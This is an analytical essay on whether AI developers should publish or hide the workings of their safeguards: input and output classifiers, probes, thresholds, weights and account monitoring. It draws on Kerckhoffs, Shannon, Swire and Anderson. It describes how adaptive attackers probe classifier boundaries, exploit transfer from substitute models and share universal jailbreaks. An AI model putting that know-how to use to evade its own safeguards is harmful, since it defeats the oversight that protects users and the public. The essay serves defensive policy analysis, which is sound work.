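# Secrecy and disclosure of AI safeguards against attackers who adapt

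## What an AI safeguard consists of and what can be hidden

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse of an AI model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, which can teach a student organic chemistry but could also help someone write malware or work on a dangerous pathogen. The companies train their models to decline harmful requests, put filters around them and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. They must decide how much of this to make public. Publishing details lets outsiders check that the measures work and lets honest customers plan for them, but it also informs people who want to get past them.

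Developers stack several safeguards because each one fails some of the time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes training the model to refuse as the first line of defence, but says this cannot yet prevent all misuse. It treats separate monitoring of inputs and outputs as standard for the most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues that when one layer fails, another can still prevent the harm. Layering helps more when the layers fail on different requests.

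### One request, from prompt to account review

When a user asks a commercial model about a flaw in a piece of software, the first safeguard to act is usually an input classifier. A safeguard classifier is a separate AI system, generally smaller than the model it protects, that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language, for example that the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons agents. It then generates synthetic examples from these rules and trains the classifier on them.

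The trained classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks or allows the request by comparing that score with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones (false positives). Developers can set the threshold according to how many false positives they will tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for Anthropic's classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

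A request that passes the input classifier goes to the model, which receives the whole conversation and any instructions from the company whose product the user is in. The model's refusal training may lead it to decline, in which case the user gets ordinary text, perhaps a sentence or two of explanation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose those test prompts itself, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that tests of the bare model measure only one layer of the stack.

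An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, so it can stop an answer partway. In Anthropic's first design, the input classifier checked only the question and the output classifier checked only the answer. Testers found that some harmful answers look harmless without the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the question and answer together.

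This raised the cost of the safeguard by about half, so they put a cheap check in front of it. The check is a probe, a small formula applied to the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally on the way to each word):

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that p estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a more computationally demanding second stage, and only that stage can block them. In a trial on live traffic, the finished system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, whereas the first generation had refused 0.38 percent. An outside attacker can see his prompt and the reply, but he can't see the activations the probe reads as long as the developer keeps the model's weights (its learned parameters) secret.

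What the user receives depends on which layer acted. According to Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals*, a failed input check returns an error code, a refusal by the model is plain text, and a classifier block arrives with a machine-readable marker. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that the marker usually names a policy area, such as cyber or biology, and that customers can have a blocked request passed to another Claude model, with a label showing the switch. OpenAI explains that its users may first get a notice that the request needs additional safety checks and then the message "This content can't be shown".

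A safeguard can also act without the user's knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists an experimental option of deliberately slowing or degrading answers in a way the user is not supposed to notice. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with an invisible limit on requests about developing rival frontier models. It made the limit visible after the protest recorded in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

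The last layer works after the model has replied. Some misuse shows only across many conversations, each of which looks harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. The company may issue a warning or, in severe cases, close the account. OpenAI also uses information about an account to decide how to handle its later requests. Many risky-looking requests in a short time can trigger temporary extra checks on everything the account sends. Astra also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI rates as higher risk, so it may refuse one account a request that it would answer for another.

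Every layer makes mistakes in both directions. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed roughly 8 percent of the tasks in the firm's general index to a weaker model. That is far above 0.05 percent, but the two figures cover different models, safeguards and mixes of requests, and a benchmark contains more technical work than everyday chat. At the account layer, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3 percent. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since many banned users never appeal and a reviewer can repeat the first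 mistake.

### What a developer could reveal or hide

A developer can disclose each part of this system separately. In rough order, from least to most sensitive, the items are these.

1. That a safeguard exists. Users find out the first time it blocks them, unless it works invisibly. Anthropic's limit on rival-model requests shows that the two can come apart: the company announced the safeguard in a published document and hid its operation in each conversation.

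2. Its architecture, meaning which layers there are, in what order, and what each one reads. An attacker who knows the architecture knows how many obstacles he faces, and can guess why an attempt failed. Other developers can copy a good design.

3. Its written policy. After relaunching Fable 5, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited use (ransomware, for instance) through high-risk and low-risk dual use to benign work such as debugging. Such a list tells a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with their owners' permission, that the model will probably refuse him. It does not mark the exact boundary, because the classifier has learned from examples and only approximates the rules.

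4. Test results. A single overall score mostly reassures. Results broken down by subject do more for outside scrutiny and also show where the defence is thin. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content.

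5. Training data. Someone who holds the examples can train a similar classifier and practise against it in private, where no developer can watch him.

6. The threshold. Alone, the number is worth little, since outsiders do not usually get the score it applies to. Joined to the score it gives the exact line. Developers tend to disclose it in vague form, as Anthropic did in announcing a wider margin, or as OpenAI does in warning customers that it may suspend access when suspicious cyber traffic exceeds "defined thresholds".

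7. The classifier's weights. With the weights and the threshold an attacker can work out every verdict of that classifier himself, without sending a request or putting an account at risk. (A probe would also require the weights of the main model.)

8. The verdict on each request. One verdict gives away almost nothing, far less than the weights would. It comes last because verdicts accumulate, whatever else the developer conceals, and because the developer can hardly withhold them: a customer whose request fails needs to know that it failed.

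*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of measures that govern models while they run, describes an enforcement system whose policy text is public at a high level but whose classifier weights and thresholds are proprietary.

### Attackers who adapt

The value of hiding any of this depends on who is attacking. Someone who pastes in a trick he found online and gives up when it fails gains little from extra information. An adaptive attacker, who changes his method in response to what he learns about the defence, is harder to stop. Such attackers exist outside the laboratory. In a report on biological misuse quoted by the news site Common Dreams, Anthropic observes that sophisticated actors know providers are looking for them and disguise their work as legitimate science.

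OpenAI's system card reports tests against both kinds of attacker. A fixed set of hostile prompts represents attackers who don't adapt. To represent those who do, automated attackers probe the model, read its answers and adjust over several turns. They get a budget of n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a defence would survive a thousand attempts only about 37 percent of the time, since (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should succeed more often.

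Attackers also differ in access. Those with full access hold the weights of the model and its safeguards and can examine or alter them on their own machines. Davies notes that attackers who can manipulate a model's weights directly can remove its guardrails altogether. Those with black-box access can send requests and see replies but learn nothing else about how the system works. Partial access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture and the policy without having the weights or the threshold. Users of commercial models start with black-box access, and everything the developer publishes about the system moves them closer to partial access.

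A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to block, but people can disagree about what qualifies. When a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. Outsiders can judge a claim like that only if they know what the core safeguards were supposed to stop, which is one practical reason to publish the policy.

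Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and in the mildest cases it unlocks only a request within the safety margin, which was probably harmless anyway. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Cunningham and colleagues count a strategy as universal when it consistently bypasses the safeguards on a majority of target questions in a domain. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a serious project, such as making a weapon, needs many answers, and an attacker who must find a new jailbreak for each one may never finish.

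To measure how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack Anthropic's classifiers with eight forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the earlier design, which had separate input and output classifiers, and one in 198,000 against the final system. The final system's rate is nearly four times lower, but it is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Paid attackers had also found none for an intermediate version, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

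### Who learns what

Attackers are only one audience for a disclosure. Honest users want the written policy and a clear verdict, so that they can tell a mistaken block from a forbidden request. Outside testers, such as government institutes and independent researchers, need enough detail to look for weaknesses efficiently. If they get no more than an ordinary customer does, they spend much of their time rediscovering the design. Other developers can reuse what works, but they are also competitors. Regulators need test results and some way of checking them to judge whether a company's claims are true.

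A developer can try to serve these groups separately through tiered disclosure, giving the public, researchers and government testers different amounts of detail. Anthropic, for example, has promised designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Honest users and attackers are much harder to separate because they open the same kinds of account and often ask similar questions, so attackers can also read any policy published for customers.

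Hiding an item on the list is justified only if it makes misuse harder for long enough to outweigh what the other audiences lose. Davies offers a rough unit for measuring this, the hours a skilled team needs to break a system. His team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours for another released six months later. He attributes gains of this kind mainly to targeted investment by the companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training. His team had still broken every system it tried, so hiding a threshold or design has to be judged by how many hours it adds.

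## Kerckhoffs's principle and whether a classifier has a key

Armies had to decide what to hide about their ciphers long before AI developers faced the same question about safeguards. In January 1883 a French military journal published Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, a survey of existing methods for sending secret orders. Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, thought most of these methods were poor. He describes a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to decipher the dispatch without it, and the officer succeeded within hours.

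Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that a whole army would use for years. Everybody accepted three of them: the cipher must work over the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and it must be easy to use. He had to argue for the other three. An enemy must be unable to break the cipher in practice, and the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. The system also "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", as Petitcolas (2023) translates it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Cryptographers now call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle.

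Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, rather than the key. If many officers carried these, the army could lose one in any engagement, so in practice only commanders in chief could use ciphers that depended on them. He rejected a perforated card designed by the Austrian colonel Fleissner, even though he thought it might be unbreakable, because it worked only as long as the enemy did not know about it.

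In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon built a mathematical theory on the same idea. He defined a secrecy system as a set of transformations that turn messages into cryptograms, each with a probability of being chosen. The key determines which transformation is used. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows all the transformations and their probabilities, but not which one was chosen. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. Under this assumption, even an ingenious system has no secrecy if it has only one key.

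A codebreaker often doesn't know what type of cipher he faces, and Shannon counted the type as part of the key in that case. The same approach can measure how much secrecy hiding a safeguard's design adds. If an attacker believes that a safeguard has one of eight designs, all equally likely, hiding the design adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the secret, and he will find the right one in at most eight guesses. Developers who publish research on their classifiers, as Google and Anthropic do, shorten the list further.

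Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), extended Kerckhoffs's principle from ciphers to computers under the name "open design". As UC Davis teaches it, a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design, though it may depend on their ignorance of specific information such as passwords or cipher keys. Saltzer had first drawn up a list of design principles from his work on Multics, an early computer system that many people could use at once, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012).

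Kerckhoffs's principle requires that a cipher's security not depend on keeping its design secret. People often shorten this to "no security through obscurity" and read it as a ban on hiding anything except the key, but a cipher that would remain secure if published can stay unpublished without violating the principle. Governments still keep some of their ciphers secret. Kerckhoffs also wanted the army to teach its methods openly, but for a separate reason. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer of the mistakes that give keys away.

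### What makes a key a good secret

A modern cipher key is often a string of 128 random bits. That is only sixteen bytes, so the owner can store it in one well-guarded place. Because a machine generates it at random, nobody can work it out from the designer's habits or aims. An attacker with no other clue has to guess, and anyone can calculate how long that will take. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so he needs about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, which would take about five billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. Each extra bit doubles the time.

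If the key leaks, the owner generates another and keeps using the same public cipher. The leak exposes only what that key protected. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, which introduces a new edition of the article, Gantmann and Akhawe observe that readers remember the rule about secrecy but often forget the one about changing the key. Petitcolas combines the two rules and concludes that, in any security system, every secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

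### Four candidates in a safeguard classifier

A classifier has several hidden parts that might serve as its key. The table compares four of them with a cipher key.

| Secret | Short | Random | Cheap to replace | Strength countable in guesses | Design survives its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher key | yes | yes | yes | yes, about 2¹²⁷ for 128 bits | yes |
| Weights | no | only partly | no, needs retraining | no, a rough copy may be enough | partly, since new weights may repeat old errors |
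| Threshold | yes, one number | no | yes, but false positives change too | yes, and the count is small | yes |
| Written policy | no | no | no | no, a reader can infer most of it | yes |
| Random seed | yes | yes | yes | yes, but the attacker need not guess it | yes |

The weights are most like a key because developers guard them closely, but they make a poor key. Training usually starts from random numbers, but the examples then make any two classifiers behave more alike, so the weights depend much more on the data than on chance. To replace them, a developer has to train a new classifier and check that it doesn't block a different set of harmless requests.

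A classifier's threshold is easy to change, but it has only a few useful values. A threshold with a thousand possible settings would be a key of about ten bits. Developers also don't choose it at random. Anthropic's researchers derived theirs from a target refusal rate on public conversations, and anyone who obtained a classifier could use that rule to recompute its threshold.

A written policy is the weakest key of the four. Everyone can guess that a company forbids help with nerve agents, and honest customers most need to read the parts that are harder to guess, such as how the company treats security research.

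A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Suppose a developer runs an expensive extra check on one request in five and uses a secret seed to pick which ones. The seed has every property of a good key, and the developer can publish the proportion and keep only the selection secret, an arrangement that game theorists have studied closely. But an attacker doesn't need to know the seed, because four out of five of his requests escape the extra check. The protection depends on the proportion of requests checked, so a longer seed would not add any.

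### What replies and similar models give away

Ciphers give something away with every message too. Shannon calculated how much text an enemy must intercept before only one solution remains plausible:

U ≈ H(K) / D

Here H(K) is the logarithm of the number of equally likely keys, and D measures the redundancy of the language, meaning how predictable its regularities make the next letter. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26! possible keys. Shannon rounded the logarithm of that number to 20, took D as 0.7 for English and got about 30 letters. The exact logarithm, 26.6, gives 38. After a line of text, only one solution is left in principle, and the message is safe only if finding it takes too much work. Shannon treated this amount of work as a separate subject because it can differ enormously between two systems with the same number of keys.

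Modern ciphers mix the key into the message so thoroughly that a guess with a single wrong bit produces nonsense, and the attacker can't tell that he was close. A classifier can't behave like that and still be useful. It has to treat similar requests alike, including ones it has never seen, so its verdict on one request is also evidence about similar requests. Each verdict gives the attacker at most one bit, but he doesn't need to recover all the weights. He needs to find the boundary between allowed and blocked requests near the one he cares about, and he can learn from each reply whether he is getting closer. A developer can make this harder by adding noise to some verdicts, though this makes the classifier somewhat worse for honest users.

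*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) contains an extreme version of this problem, for a classification task built from encryption. The classifier can defend itself only with the keys it has stored, and it is too small to store all of them. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can detect which keys the classifier holds, then choose an attack for which it has no key. Because the task is artificial, the result does not provide an estimate of how many requests an attacker would need against a real safeguard. It does show that a secret inside a classifier is not always safe, even if nobody can read the weights.

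An attacker can also learn about a classifier without sending it anything, by studying a similar one. Inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task, which researchers call transfer. Transfer weakens the protection gained by keeping the weights secret, because a substitute that makes the same mistakes is nearly as useful to an attacker as the original. If one in ten inputs that fool the substitute also fooled the real classifier, the attacker would need about ten attempts on average against the real one. That rate is only illustrative, and the true rate for safeguards that read text could be much lower. Ciphers don't have this weakness, because a key that is merely similar to the right one does not decrypt the message.

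Transfer also limits how much retraining helps after a leak. If a developer trains new weights on the old examples, the new classifier may have many of the old blind spots. The developer would also have to change the examples or the architecture, and either change takes longer than generating a new cipher key.

### Classifiers built with a key

Several research groups have tried to give classifiers a real key. They worked mostly with image classifiers, which are usually attacked with adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gets them wrong. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a secret transformation inside the system and leaves everything else public. The attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and sees the output for every input he tries. The paper reports that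 the system withstood most of the best-known attacks.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) gives each label a secret code. The network computes a code from the input, and the system treats the input as an attack if that code isn't close enough to any label's code. The number of possible codes grows exponentially, as with a cipher key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) monitors the network's activations for patterns that should not occur with honest inputs, and keeps secret which activations it monitors and by what rule. A vendor could sell one version to the mass market and another to industry, so that an attack developed on the first would fail on the second. The vendor could also change the rule after an attack.

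The papers that propose these designs state their limits. *Sitatapatra* (2019) builds secret mathematical functions into an image network so that attacks on one system will not work on another with a different key. It concedes that an opponent who can observe a protected system's inputs and outputs can still construct attacks against that system. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a secret key before the model sees it, and argues that a secret is acceptable in a public design if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Replacing this key requires retraining the model. The paper also assumes that the attacker never sees the model's outputs under the correct key, which is no longer true of a chat service once it returns a verdict.

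The inventors ran these tests themselves, on images, and withstanding well-known attacks is a weaker result than withstanding an attack designed for the particular defence. It would therefore be rash to assume that a keyed classifier is nearly as strong as a cipher. It is more plausible that a key limits how far one successful attack spreads, because even the inventors who concede most still make this narrower claim. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) extends the claim to ImageNet, a large image collection, by starting from an existing model and giving each classifier its own key, so that an attacker who reconstructs one does not automatically defeat the others.

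AI developers could copy that idea by running classifiers with different keys for different groups of accounts. A jailbreak posted online would then fail for some of the people who tried it. But each variant would need its own training and false-positive checks, and *Sitatapatra* describes individual keys as impractical for products that sell for a few dollars.

### Obscurity as an extra layer

Some opponents of Kerckhoffs argued that wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher only has to hold that long, and that an army that can change its key at will needn't worry much if the enemy occasionally breaks it. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages stay important for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve him. Once the enemy has solved one message, he can also immediately read every other message in the same key. Kerckhoffs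 agreed that users must be able to change the key, but he thought it a mistake to count on their managing to do so in the middle of a long campaign.

His first two replies apply fully to AI. Instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous for years, and a universal jailbreak gets answers to every request in its class, just as a broken key exposes every message encrypted with it. The third reply is weaker today, because a developer that runs a safeguard on its own servers has no field officers to reach and can change a threshold for every user at once. It can also keep the design among a few staff, whereas Kerckhoffs objected to secret systems because so many people had to be entrusted with them. Shannon's reason for pessimism still holds, however, because an attacker can learn about the system from its replies even if nobody leaks the design.

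Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves room for both sides. In its 2008 guide to server security, NIST tells administrators that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation secret. NIST's *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021) addresses a harder case, in which skilled and patient attackers may already have a foothold inside. Dispel, a company that promotes moving-target defence, writes in *What the new NIST 800-160 Vol 2 means* that the recommended techniques include deception, diversity, unpredictability and moving parts of the system. A moving-target defence keeps changing the system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. NIST says its guidance is meant to limit damage by hindering an attacker's movement through a system, increasing his work and reducing his time.

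*Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2021), from MITRE, whose framework NIST built on, adds that unpredictability and deception should be "user-transparent". In engineering, this usually means that legitimate users don't notice them. That is feasible inside a company network, where employees have no reason to open a decoy file, but much harder for a public chatbot, as the protest over Anthropic's invisible limit on Fable 5 showed.

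How much security a hidden setting adds depends largely on how often it changes. If an attacker needs two hours to find a secret threshold, changing it every week means he has to spend two hours every week instead of just once. But changing the threshold mainly stops attacks that only just got through, because a jailbreak that the classifier scores as entirely harmless will still pass.

The best argument for obscurity is that present safeguards are weak. Adding two hours to the time needed to guess a 128-bit key makes no practical difference, but Davies's team spent about seven hours on one of the stronger models, and two more would be an increase of more than a quarter. As long as no published design is as strong as a good cipher, a secret worth only a few bits can provide a noticeable share of the total protection.

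But the critics are right that a developer should not count on those hours. Once one attacker publishes what he found, no other attacker has to spend them, and the developer may not learn of it. A developer who hides a threshold or a seed should therefore be able to say that the safeguard would still be good enough if the secret came out. If he can't, the system depends on the secret in the way Kerckhoffs ruled out, and he should treat it as only as safe as it would be with the secret exposed. Hiding the architecture or the test results, unlike hiding a seed, also keeps out reviewers who might find a flaw before an attacker does.

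## When publishing a defence helps defenders more than attackers

Outside reviewers and attackers can both read a published defence, so a developer deciding whether to publish has to compare what each group gains. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, proposed a way to do this in 2004. He began with two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the programmers' "no security through obscurity" and the Second World War's "loose lips sink ships".

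According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises his article, Swire judges a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It can tip attackers off to a weakness they would otherwise have missed, but it can also teach defenders a fix or alert more of them to the problem. Supporters of open-source software believe that publishing code helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while publishing military plans helps attackers a lot and defenders little. A warning about a new kind of attack may help both sides a lot, in which case the owner does best to share it within a trusted group. Some facts help neither side much because anyone can already find them, so hiding them achieves nothing.

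### What moves the balance

Secrecy works best against an attacker who gets only one try. Swire's early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser who doesn't know about the pit will probably fall in, but the pit loses its value if he can come back many times, see how it works, or tell others where it is. Computer attackers can often do all three. At the time, the US military reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems, and players of a new video game posted its secrets online almost as soon as it came out.

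Defenders can recover some of the advantage with a moving-target defence, shifting the pits at random between attacks. They can also use hidden cameras, which an intruder can walk past many times without noticing, whereas everyone nearby learns about a pit the first time it works. Swire therefore thought that surveillance should usually stay secret even where open design suits the rest of a system.

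Disclosure helps defenders more when many people have to fix their own copies of a system, the owner can't inform only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to make the repair. An army knows who its soldiers are and can give them orders, so it gains less from publishing. Disclosure also does little good when nobody knows how to fix the flaws. Swire mentions periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best cipher-makers produced. Publishing a cipher's flaws at such a time would mostly have told more people how to exploit them.

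Critics doubted that anyone could measure these conditions well. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, focused on how much an attacker learns from each attempt, because a defender who underestimates this will trust a secret for too long. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate. Aitel (2004), in *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, objected that Swire used "attack" to mean both attacking a computer on a network and analysing a program for flaws. Researchers normally analyse a program on their own machines, where they can restart it as often as they like. Aitel named web applications as one of the few exceptions, because they run on someone else's machine.

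### Anderson's symmetry argument

Using Swire's model requires judging how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions it helps both equally. His paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from a finding about software reliability, that engineers who want a large program to run for 100,000 hours between failures must test it for at least that long.

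Testers tend to find the most obvious flaws first. Suppose that each random test hits a particular flaw with probability ε. The chance that the flaw survives t tests is about e^(−εt). Adding up the surviving flaws, each weighted by its own ε, gives the probability E that the next test will fail:

E(t) = ∫ ε ρ(ε) e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t

Here ρ(ε) describes how many flaws there are at each level of ε. Anderson and two colleagues had argued that in a well-tested program ρ(ε) is close to K/ε, so rare flaws far outnumber common ones. The integral is then K/t, so doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. The constant K reflects the initial quality of the code.

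Suppose that closing the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems. If the testers had full access and only the attacker works blind, he finds flaws at the lower rate K/(λt). But if the testers also worked blind, their t tests were worth only t/λ tests with full access, so someone with full access would find flaws at the rate λK/t. The blind attacker is λ times slower, so his rate is K/t, the same as if the design had been open to everyone.

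The cancellation depends on both sides having the same access. The table shows the average time an attacker would need to find the next flaw if K = 1, λ = 5 and the testers have put in 10,000 hours.

| Testers' access | Attacker's access | Hours to next flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 10,000 |
| Blind | Blind | 10,000 |
| Full | Blind | 50,000 |
| Blind | Full | 2,000 |

Anderson thought the advantage in the third row would fade for commercial software. A company might have a few dozen testers with the source code, but tens of thousands of outside users would soon do far more testing without it.

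Anderson's result assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that testers search at random, and that someone repairs each flaw as soon as a tester finds it. He was more interested in cases where these assumptions fail than in the theorem. According to one study, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing internally about which department was to blame. Hostile testers also find more than paid ones. After Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students worked hard to break the encryption.

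A system with very many rare flaws favours the attacker, even if both sides have the same access. Anderson imagines a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand, so the chance that the defender has already removed the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand.

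### The conditions for a safeguard classifier

Sending a request to a chatbot takes little effort, and an attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again. A hidden rule in a safeguard classifier is therefore much like Swire's pit. But Aitel's distinction matters here, because as long as the developer keeps the weights secret, every attempt has to pass through its servers and may get the attacker's account banned. Account monitoring is more like the camera, since a banned attacker learns that the company noticed him, but not which of his requests led to the ban.

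Attackers also share what they find. Davies's team broke one model with an attack that was already public. Security experts told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly, partly because beginners who followed a script got stuck when one step failed. A jailbreak that works when pasted has fewer steps that can fail, so AI developers should probably expect knowledge of attacks to spread faster than Swire expected.

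Few people can repair a safeguard classifier, because customers can't retrain it and only the developer can install a new version. In Swire's terms, an AI company is closer to an army than to an open-source project, since it controls every copy and can brief the few outsiders who help it. *Security by Obscurity*, from the Princeton policy centre CITP, adds that armies keep ships' routes secret because they can't encrypt a troopship. A developer whose classifier has no real equivalent of an encryption key is in much the same position. But the company can privately brief only people it already knows, so a stranger with a better idea never hears about the problem.

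Controlling every copy also weakens an argument against disclosure that Anderson takes from the security researcher Eric Rescorla. Rescorla's argument is that if flaws are independent, fixing one makes software hardly any safer, while announcing it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack. A developer that runs the classifier itself has no unpatched copies once it installs the new version. Other companies whose classifiers have the same flaw are still at risk.

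The assumption of immediate repair is often wrong for classifiers. A developer can sometimes block a known trick with a filtering rule the same day, but it will often have to collect examples, retrain the classifier and check for false positives. Attackers can use a published flaw in the meantime. Anderson also assumes that a repaired flaw never returns, but a retrained classifier may miss something the previous version caught.

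A better design can achieve more than a long series of repairs. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers to check questions and answers together, which in Anderson's terms lowered K. If the K/t rule held for the earlier classifiers, Anthropic's testers would have needed nearly four times as much testing and fixing to match the apparent gain from the redesign.

### Fixable bugs and shared weaknesses

If a classifier doesn't recognise one uncommon name for a dangerous substance, the developer can fix this by adding examples and retraining. Publishing the bug after that gives attackers little help against this classifier and lets other developers check theirs for the same gap.

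All classifiers of the same type share some weaknesses. An output classifier that reads only the answer can't catch harmful answers that look harmless without the question, however much it is retrained, so Anthropic had to change the architecture. Attacks that transfer between similar models are even harder to deal with, because nobody has a general fix.

Anderson describes one technology with weaknesses of this sort, the special cryptographic processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For some twenty years, few people outside the payment industry looked at the design. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the processors lost most of their protective value. Both sides can cite this case. Obscurity probably spared the banks many attacks, but it also kept away the people who could have shown that the design needed replacing.

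Whether to publish a shared weakness depends largely on how soon attackers would find it anyway. Suppose that a developer working in secret needs T months to repair it, and that in each month attackers find it on their own at a rate r, after which they all know. If the developer says nothing, attackers can be expected to exploit the weakness for this many months:

T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With T = 12 and r = 0.1, this is about 5 months. Publishing at once exposes the weakness until the repair is ready, so it is the better choice only if outside help cuts the repair time from 12 months to less than 5. At r = 0.02 the figure is 1.3 months, so publishing would rarely be the better choice. At r = 0.5 it is 10 months, so a modest speed-up would be enough.

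These rates are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of r for real classifiers. Shostack compared the spread of such knowledge to a market and observed that it is hard to know how good the underground market is.

If a weakness can't be repaired, publishing it increases attacks without leading to a fix, so Swire's reasoning favours secrecy. The main argument for publishing it is accountability, which Swire also counts in favour of openness. Customers and regulators who don't know about the weakness may rely on the classifier too much.

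### Which items to publish

Neither Swire nor Anderson wrote about AI safeguards, so the table below applies their reasoning to the list of things a developer could reveal.

| Item | Swire: who gains more? | Anderson: who can search better, and do repairs follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a safeguard | Publish. Users find out anyway. | Makes little difference. |
| Architecture | Publish. Other developers can reuse it. | Publish if outsiders report flaws and the developer fixes them. |
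| Written policy | Publish. Customers need it, and attackers can guess most of it. | Publish. Testers need an agreed definition of a flaw. |
| Test results | Publish totals. Share weak subjects privately until repairs are ready. | Publish totals along with the testing effort, so that outsiders can estimate K/t. |
| Training data | Share with trusted developers and testers. | Give to testers only. |
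| Threshold | Keep secret. Outsiders can't repair anything with it. | Give to testers only. |
| Weights | Keep secret, except from trusted testers. | Give to testers only. |
| Verdicts | Show blocks, which users notice anyway. Keep monitoring rules secret. | Both sides need them in order to search. |

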